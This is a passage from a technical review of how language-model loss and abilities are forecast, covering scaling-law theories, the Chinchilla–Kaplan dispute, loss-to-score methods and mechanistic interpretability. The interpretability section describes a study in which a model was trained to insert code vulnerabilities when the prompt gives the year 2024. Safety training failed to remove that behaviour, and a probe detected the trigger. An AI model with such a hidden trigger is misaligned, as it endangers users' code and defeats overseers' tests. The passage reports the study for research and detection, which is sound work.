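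The theory also predicts a separate learning curve for each length of context. On TinyStories, the curve for 16 tokens should be a copy of the curve for 4 tokens, shifted to about 11 times as much data and scaled down by 36%. The curves lined up in most cases. With the LLaMA-style network, they lined up best when $\beta$ was about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. A $\beta$ of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, yet the network's overall loss was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

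The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to make good use of any context within its reach. If that learning were slow, it would set the exponent instead. In tests on TinyStories with contexts of up to 12 tokens, learning was fast enough every time. Cagnetta's team expect shallow networks and the fixed kernels of the previous section to violate this assumption.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, but it needs a trained model. Nobody can measure $\gamma$ by counting, because almost every long context occurs only once, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of the network trained on the most data. Other architectures gave consistent values. The researchers also appear to have fitted both $\gamma$ and the learning curves without subtracting a floor. This treats the prediction and the measurement alike, but it means that the 12% may describe the total loss over the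 range tested. Barkeshli and colleagues found data exponents of about 0.5 for two-layer networks trained on web text, but they fitted a floor, so their exponents are not directly comparable with these.

The tests were also small. The useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models can take in more than 100,000 at once and train on trillions. The theory covers only the data-limited regime, in which the network is large enough and trained for long enough that only more data would help. It does not cover the case where a developer divides a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The theory also leaves the constant $A$ undetermined, so it predicts the rate of improvement but not the loss itself.

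### Rival explanations

An older theory, by Sharma and Kaplan, relates the exponent to the number of dimensions needed to describe the data. If a network approximates its target by dividing the space of inputs into small pieces, halving the width of every piece takes 4 times as many pieces in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Data with more dimensions should therefore give a smaller exponent.

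Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network learns discrete skills, which they call quanta. A skill might be recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, and the network has either learned it or not. The theory assumes that networks learn the most frequently used skills first, and that the $k$-th most common skill is useful on a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. After $n$ skills, the excess loss comes from all the rarer ones:

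$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, $n$ grows in proportion to the size of the network, so the exponent for parameters is $\alpha$. If every skill needs the same number of examples, learning rare skills takes much more text, and the exponent for data is only $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a network with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills and cuts its excess loss by 60%. Ten times the data gives only about five times as many skills and cuts excess loss by 48%. Repeating the same text does not help the network learn the rarest skills, so *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) counts only unique tokens when it adapts the model.

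Michaud's team confirmed the mechanism on an artificial task made of 500 small puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The network learned each puzzle suddenly, but its average loss fell smoothly because it learned different puzzles at different times.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looks instead at how a network stores what it has learned. A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ fully separate directions, but language has many more features. The network therefore stores features as overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{m}$ and the resulting error is proportional to its square, so doubling $m$ halves the excess loss. In a toy model with strong superposition, this held whether feature frequencies fell linearly, exponentially or as a power law, though very skewed frequencies changed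 the exponent. With weak superposition, the model behaved as the discrete-skills theory predicts, and only power-law frequencies produced a power law in the loss.

Across four families of open language models, the measured exponent for width was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. The superposition theory treats tokens as the features and leaves out the processing between a network's input and output. Because it does not cover scaling with data, it could be true alongside the theory of Cagnetta's team. It conflicts more directly with the discrete-skills theory, under which changing how often each skill is useful should change the exponent for model size. If superposition sets that exponent, the change should usually have no effect on it.

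Existing measurements do not settle this conflict, partly because the two groups compared their theories with different exponents. Michaud's team measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models, which means that doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 6%. Liu, Liu and Gore also checked their theory against an exponent of 0.35 from a fit to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, which means that doubling the parameters cuts the loss above the floor by about 22%. Much of the gap between the exponents probably comes from treating the floor differently.

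Barkeshli's team challenge the common assumption that power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data. They trained two-layer neural networks to predict random walks on a graph of about 8,000 points joined at random. Neither the connections nor the walks follow a power law, but the loss did, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. A power law in the loss is therefore not, on its own, evidence for any theory that derives it from the data. The result does not refute the formula from Cagnetta's team, which does not apply here because correlations in a random walk fade exponentially. The networks must have improved by estimating the probability of each step more accurately, not by using longer contexts.

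### Could discrete skills connect loss to abilities?

If doubling the data cuts the excess loss by 12%, the model may have remembered more names, become better at arithmetic or improved a little at everything. The theory from Cagnetta's team helps a little, because it predicts that models learn patterns spanning longer stretches of text later. But being able to use 40 tokens of context is not the kind of ability forecasters want to predict.

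The discrete-skills theory could in principle be used to forecast a network's abilities. Michaud's team suggest doing this by estimating how often an ability would help to predict the training text. For example, if a skill helps with one token in 10 million and a network needs 1,000 examples to learn it, the network should acquire the skill after about 10 billion tokens. To forecast a real ability this way, a developer would need to know which skills it requires, how common they are and how many examples each one takes to learn.

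Michaud and colleagues tried to find the skills in a real model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing number sequences. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 implied by the theory for Pythia. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is also compatible with the −1.35 implied by the Chinchilla exponent. Loss on most individual tokens fell at several model sizes instead of only once. The theory can explain this if most tokens depend on many skills, but the researchers acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

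Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found support for part of this account in a much larger study, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the time when the model learned that token. The distribution of these times, combined with a single average shape for the drop in loss, closely reproduced the rate at which the overall loss fell. Models learned tokens in books and general web text earlier than tokens in code.

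This was a reconstruction rather than a forecast, because Wang's team took the learning times from the same runs. Fitting one S-curve to each token also picks out the largest drop, so it cannot rule out several smaller steps. In a more practical test, the team gave extra weight to texts whose tokens were due to be learned in the next stretch of training, and the validation loss fell 11% faster.

When a model learns a skill depends on its other skills as well as on how common the skill is. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the discrete-skills theory predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add dependencies between skills, so that a network learns a skill sooner if it is common and if existing skills make it easier to learn.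 On artificial logic puzzles, their version predicted the parameter exponent to within 6% and the data exponent to within 27%. Networks learned simpler puzzles before the composite ones built on them when both were about equally common. But when the composite puzzles were five times as common, networks learned most of them first, apparently by finding shortcuts. The order therefore depends on the mix of data as well as on the logical structure of the skills. Minniti's team have not tested their version on natural language.

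Real language models learn tasks in a fairly stable order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. One task was to turn a verb into its "-ing" form, and a composite task was to do that and then put the result in capitals. The order in which models reached 80% accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, even though their training data differed. The agreement fell substantially when the researchers set the threshold relative to each model's best score. Models learned composite tasks no earlier than their parts in 54 of 76 cases.

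The same study predicted the learning curves of composite tasks that it had left out of the fit, using the curves of tasks with similar internal representations in the model. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. However, the method derives a task's representation from prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it cannot forecast an ability that no available model has yet.

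## Extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones

A developer can forecast a planned model's loss by extrapolating from smaller models, without knowing why loss falls. The small runs reflect the developer's data, architecture and optimiser, so nobody has to describe these in equations. A fitted curve also gives the loss itself and the best way to divide compute between model size and data, both of which the theory from Cagnetta's team leaves out.

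The best-known success is Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind introduced in 2022. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 smaller models and concluded that the same compute would produce a better model with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, more than 7 points above Gopher. In one of the three methods they used to reach their conclusion, the largest runs used $3\times10^{21}$ operations, so applying it to Gopher's budget meant extrapolating almost 200-fold in compute.

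### The loss formula

Hoffmann's team described the loss of all their models with one formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, where $A$ sets the size of that loss and $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The constants $B$ and $\beta$ do the same for the extra loss from finite data.

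In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs. They estimated a floor of $E = 1.8172$, with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for model size, and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for data.

For Chinchilla, the parameter term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the predicted loss is 1.974. For Gopher, the two terms are 0.0503 and 0.1321, and the predicted loss is 2.000. The formula therefore predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla at roughly equal compute.

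It also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. Raising $N$ by 1% lowers the loss by about 1% of $\alpha A/N^\alpha$, and raising $D$ by 1% lowers it by about 1% of $\beta B/D^\beta$. Both changes take the same extra compute, because compute is about $6ND$, so the best split makes these two quantities equal. Both are 0.028 for Chinchilla, but they are 0.018 and 0.048 for Gopher, so 1% more data would have lowered Gopher's loss nearly three times as much as 1% more parameters.

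Solving for the best split at every budget gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, so model size and data should both grow roughly as the square root of compute. At Chinchilla's scale, this means about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models for much longer because small models are cheaper to run. For example, Olmo 3 used about 170 tokens per parameter in its main pretraining phase.

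### How Kaplan and Hoffmann came to disagree

Kaplan and colleagues had published a different rule in 2020. In their fit, the best model size grew with compute as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.27}$. By this rule, a developer with 1,000 times the compute would make the model about 155 times as large and train it on 6.5 times as much text. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both about 32-fold. The earlier rule was influential, and developers trained GPT-3, Gopher and several other large models on only about 300 billion tokens.

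Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the difference on the learning rate schedule. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Many of Kaplan's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

Two later papers settled most of the dispute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traced it to Kaplan's use of small models and a parameter count that left out embeddings. A network with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 26 million parameters in its embedding table, a large share of the total in a small model, and this share becomes tiny as models grow. Kaplan's formula for loss against compute also had no constant term for the loss that remains however much compute is used. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024)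 reproduced Kaplan's result by copying the original batch size, schedule and way of counting. It also identified the length of the learning rate warm-up and the lack of separate tuning at each model size as causes.

Hoffmann's team also made a mistake. Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but their other two methods supported about 20, the ratio they used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data from the colours of points in a published chart and found that the constants fitted it poorly. A lead author on Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The same fault produced an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification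 of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later extracted the data from the same chart more precisely and confirmed an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval more than forty times as wide as the original.

The two sets of constants show what a flawed fit does to a forecast. The table uses 20 tokens per parameter throughout.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss with corrected constants | Loss with original constants |
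|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.530 | 2.531 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.131 | 2.106 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.878 | 1.795 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.817 | 1.693 |

The loss forecasts are almost identical for the smallest model but differ by 0.05 at Chinchilla's size. Under the corrected fit, lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.05 would take about ten times as much compute.

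Even a well-fitted formula gets less reliable the further you extrapolate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula described Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the lower-compute runs, it predicted the higher-compute runs less accurately as the gap in compute widened.

### Why small models need more tuning

Extrapolating from tiny models would take much less compute, but researchers have often found scaling laws unreliable below about 100 million parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the main problem is poor tuning. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. At each size, they tried random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size, and used the best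 results.

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | no visible law |
| 16 | too noisy to fit reliably |
| 64 | clear law, weak extrapolation |
| 256 | accurate law |

Small models need a wide search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the setting combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries have a 28% chance of finding such a combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A short search makes the smallest models look worse than they are, which distorts the curve.

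With tuned models, six different ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable scaling laws. This suggests that the counting method, which mattered in the dispute over Kaplan's rule, matters less than tuning. Searching for good settings is also practical on small models. If data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

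Long extrapolations remained unreliable even with thorough tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several different samples of runs. The curves agreed closely near the data, but the estimated floor $E$ varied widely, and the floor makes up most of the predicted loss for very large models.

Assumptions about the floor affected a comparison between two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep activations at a steady scale. Putting them before each block worked better at every size tested. When each design had its own fitted floor, the extrapolated curves predicted that putting the layers after each block would eventually work better, but when both designs shared a floor, putting them before each block stayed ahead. The researchers could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right, so they relied on the comparison at sizes close to those tested and on how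 hard each design was to tune.

### From loss to task scores

To forecast a task score, developers often use a two-step method. They first predict the loss from compute, then predict the score from the loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the usual curve for the second step:

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}}$$

Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the height of the rise, $L_0$ is the loss at its midpoint and $k$ is its steepness, which is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

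Suppose a test has four options per question, so that $b = 0.25$, and we estimate $a = 0.70$, $L_0 = 2.2$ and $k = -10$ from earlier models. With the corrected constants in the table above, the 1-billion-parameter model should score 27%, the 10-billion one 72% and the 70-billion one 88%. With the original constants, the predicted score for the 10-billion one would be 75%. The curve is steep there, so a difference of 0.025 in the loss changes the score by almost 4 points.

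The second step also needs models that have already begun to improve. If every available model scored about 27%, many different curves would fit equally well, and the developer could not tell where scores would start to rise. Real tasks often follow less regular patterns than this curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that simple laws fit closely in only 39% of cases.

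OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss and its score on a task, each directly from compute. It forecast the loss shortly after training began, using a power law with a constant floor. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used no partial results from GPT-4's own run. It measured the loss on its own codebase, which was not in the training data. OpenAI described the forecast as highly accurate but published no numerical error.

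The HumanEval forecast, described earlier, relied on a different quantity:

$$-\text{average of }\log(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

If a model solves each problem 37% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.0, and at 61% it is 0.5. It falls smoothly towards zero as the model improves, much as loss falls towards its floor. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. This kind of law therefore can't be used to predict when a model will start to solve problems that all the smaller models fail. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones.

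### When equal loss means equal ability

The second step of the two-step method is useful only if models with the same loss have similar abilities. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They changed one part of the training set-up at a time and checked whether this changed the relationship between text loss and test loss (the model's loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions).

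The pretraining data had by far the largest effect. The architecture had little effect, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost none. The table compares Llama, a standard transformer, with Mamba, which processes text differently. All six models had about 420 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Pretraining data | Architecture | Average loss on general text | Average loss on test answers |
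|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same average loss on general text as the one trained on C4, but it did much better on the tests. The models trained on the Pile had the lowest text loss but did worse on the tests than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. When trained on the same data, the two architectures had similar average results, though they differed more on individual tests. On one set of easy science questions, for example, the two FineWeb-Edu models had losses of 5.27 and 5.73.

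On a harder set of science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answer followed a smooth curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie and colleagues checked accuracy directly on several multiple-choice tests. Models trained on the same text followed a common trend on each test, but the trends were sometimes noisy, and accuracy did not always rise as loss fell.

These results help developers compare architectures trained on the same data, because an architecture that needs less compute to reach a given loss should also need less to reach the corresponding abilities. Developers who change the data have to measure the relationship between loss and scores again. This is a serious limitation, since developers often change the data from one generation of models to the next, as Olmo's developers did.

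### Inferring abilities from public models

Few researchers can afford to train their own series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead used 77 existing base models from 21 families. It took their scores on eight standard benchmarks and looked for the combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is close to an overall average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

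The method treats these combinations as a short list of abilities, $S_m$, for each model $m$. It then assumes that

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{y_m}{1-y_m} \approx w\cdot S_m + c$$

The first equation relates abilities to training compute $C_m$, with separate constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for each model family $f$. The second predicts the score $y_m$ on a new task from the abilities, using the same weights $w$ and constant $c$ for all families. Ten times as much compute raised the first ability by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family and by 0.17 in the Pythia family, so raw compute is a poor way to compare models from different developers.

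Ruan and colleagues fitted the second equation to weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. For the two language tasks below, they fitted it to 47 models and tested it on 30. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit for the weaker group by three quarters, because too many of its models could already do the sums. The table shows typical errors in points, converted from their squared errors.

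| Task | Typical error using compute | Typical error using abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The improvement is large, though an error of 10 points is still too big for many decisions. Ruan's team also published their formulas in May 2024, checked them four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the forecasts held up. On AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from weaker models with a typical error of about 1.5 points, but two models are a very small sample.

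The method needs a model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it is best suited to predicting how an existing model will do on a new task. Ruan's team warn that it cannot be applied directly to decisions about pretraining. The method also assumes that test questions have not leaked into the training data, since a leak could inflate the benchmark scores and the forecasts built on them.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

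Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, instead of using fixed formulas, to predict how scores change during training. They used 144 public training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes a model's scores from the first 20% of a run and its probabilities for 256,000 individual tokens, then forecasts the scores for the other 80%.

Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for the loss-to-score curve described above. The older method had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu's team gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. The tests included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model used to train the network had 1 billion. About 78% of the true scores fell inside ranges meant to contain 80%, so the stated uncertainty was close to right. Given a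 pair of runs, the network correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the older method.

About 90% of the reduction in error came from using the history of scores. The rest came from the token probabilities, and replacing them with average probabilities removed the benefit. The method is therefore most useful for deciding whether to continue a training run. It cannot forecast a model's scores before training begins, and Hu's team tested it only on classification tasks.

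### The best score a compute budget can buy

Models built with similar compute can score very differently, partly because of post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed at each level of pretraining compute, instead of the average score. They fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones.

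Zhang's team tested whether the boundaries hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. Each period after the first was three months long, and the final one ended in March 2025.

| Benchmark | Boundary at $10^{24}$ operations | Stability between periods |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 70.0% | stable |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 56.3% | stable |
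| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 53.5% | stable |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4% | stable |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 82.8% | some early movement |
| Hard mathematics (MATH level 5) | 53.9% | rose over time |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That margin is the error in the share of models, not in predicted scores. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignores compute. Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that the earlier period had covered, so they tested whether the boundaries last but not whether they extend to larger models.

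A boundary that changes little from one quarter to the next can still change a lot over a longer period. In a separate fit by model size, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on hard mathematics between the earliest and latest dates. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, though some of that rise may have come from training on more data per parameter.

The boundaries also depend on how the models are tested. Olmo 3.1 Think, whose main pretraining phase took about $10^{24}$ operations, scored 57.5% on GPQA in its developers' own tests, 15 points above the boundary for that amount of compute. Zhang's team followed a public leaderboard's fixed procedure, so the score and the boundary are not directly comparable, and the boundary is not a reliable ceiling on what a model can do under other conditions.

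## The case for reading abilities from a network's internal mechanisms

Two networks can give the same answers on every test and still work in different ways. Suppose both correctly add every pair of numbers a developer tries, but one has memorised the answers and the other has learned to add. They will give different answers on new pairs. Their test scores can't show which one will be right, and every forecast based only on test results has this weakness.

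Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm a network uses. Anyone who knows the algorithm can work out its output for every input it handles, including inputs nobody has tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment with a behaviour that tests can miss. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to stop the model inserting vulnerabilities, and tests that gave the year as 2023 would never have revealed that it did so.

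A developer who understood the mechanism could predict such a failure before any user met it. The same knowledge could reveal abilities a model has but doesn't show, perhaps because post-training taught it to refuse or because the testers used a poor prompt. It could also reveal an ability forming during training, before any score rises.

### Probing and intervention

Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

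The simplest way to find out what an activation contains is to train a probe. This is a small classifier that takes an activation $x$ and predicts some property of the input, such as whether a word is a verb:

$$\hat y = g(Wx + b)$$

The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ to labelled examples, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. A flexible probe can score well by memorising, so researchers also train it on random labels. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, the 35-point difference is better evidence than the 95%.

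Probes can be useful even without an explanation of the mechanism. For the model with the 2024 trigger, researchers built a probe from texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe ranked prompts with the trigger above prompts without it more than 99% of the time, though its training examples did not include the trigger. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

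To test whether the network uses an activation, researchers replace it and see what happens to the output. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe three common replacements: zero, the activation's average over a dataset, and its value on a different input. They demonstrate the third, called activation patching, on a network that classifies sounds. While the network processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one early module with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching either of the next two modules also changed the answer.

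Patching every component separately is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with a gradient:

$$\Delta M \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial x}\cdot(\tilde x - x)$$

Here $M$ is a measure of the output, and $\tilde x$ is the activation on the other input. Two runs of the network and one gradient calculation give estimates for every component, but the estimates become unreliable when the change in activation is large.

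A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Researchers check a proposed circuit by switching it off, and then by switching off everything else. Suppose a model scores 80% on a task, 20% with the circuit off and 60% with only the circuit on. Switching off the circuit then removes three quarters of the score, and the circuit alone reproduces three quarters of it. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen components gives a baseline. If switching off a circuit has no effect, the network may still use it, because another part of the network may do the same job.

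### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a longer list of features $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from the list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

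ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by $\lambda$, so it favours explanations that use few features. For example, suppose an activation contains two features with strengths of 3 and 0.4, whose directions are perpendicular and have length 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the objective is lowest when the autoencoder records the strengths as 2.5 and 0, which omits the weaker feature from the explanation.

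Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They don't have to choose the concepts in advance, but Cirillo and colleagues warn that the concept a researcher is looking for may not be among the features. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 70 + 60 gives 17. They trained the one-layer network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

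The trained network places each number on a circle. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_ka$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and the network stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using standard identities:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$

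This gives the position of the sum. The output layer scores each possible answer $c$ by how close it is to that position:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ set how much each frequency counts. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

At $k=14$, for example, 70 is 76/113 of the way round the circle and 60 is 49/113 of the way round. Together they make one full turn and 12/113 of another, which is the position of 17. But 25 is next to it, at 11/113, so a single frequency barely separates the two answers. This network used five frequencies, and the table shows the scores for 70 + 60 if all five have equal weight.

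| Answer | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing the network's logits with values from the formula. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the logits, and using its values reduced the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so what it left out was mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did not.

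They then used two new measures to look back over the network's training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when it can use only the five frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when it can use everything except those five. A network that has memorised its answers should have a low excluded loss, because memorised answers don't depend on a few frequencies.

| Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
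|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | begins to fall | rises | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The circuit for addition was therefore growing for thousands of epochs before the test score showed it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorised answers was masking the circuit's output. The circuit could produce the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised ones, and test accuracy jumped. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, test accuracy never jumped.

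This is the leading example of predicting from internals, because the algorithm explains the network's answers on nearly 9,000 pairs it never trained on, and internal measures changed long before the score did. But Nanda's team could calculate restricted loss only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used. Their measure of how strongly the weights concentrated on a few frequencies doesn't require that knowledge, but it rose sharply only during cleanup. They acknowledge that they can't predict when such a jump will happen.

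The task was also unusually easy to study. The network had one layer and one task, the researchers could list every possible input, and the mathematics already existed. Even multiplication modulo 113 looked much harder to interpret, because earlier analyses found that networks used every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that those analyses used the wrong kind of frequency. Every number modulo 113 except 0 is a power of 3, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 81 is $3^4$ and 7 is $3^8$, so their product is $3^{12}$, which is 2. When researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, they find that the network again uses only a few frequencies, but nobody has comparable mathematics for debugging a program or writing an essay.

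An account of one network may not apply to another either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that networks trained on modular addition can learn a different algorithm, nicknamed "pizza", and that one network can run several algorithms in parallel.

### Induction heads

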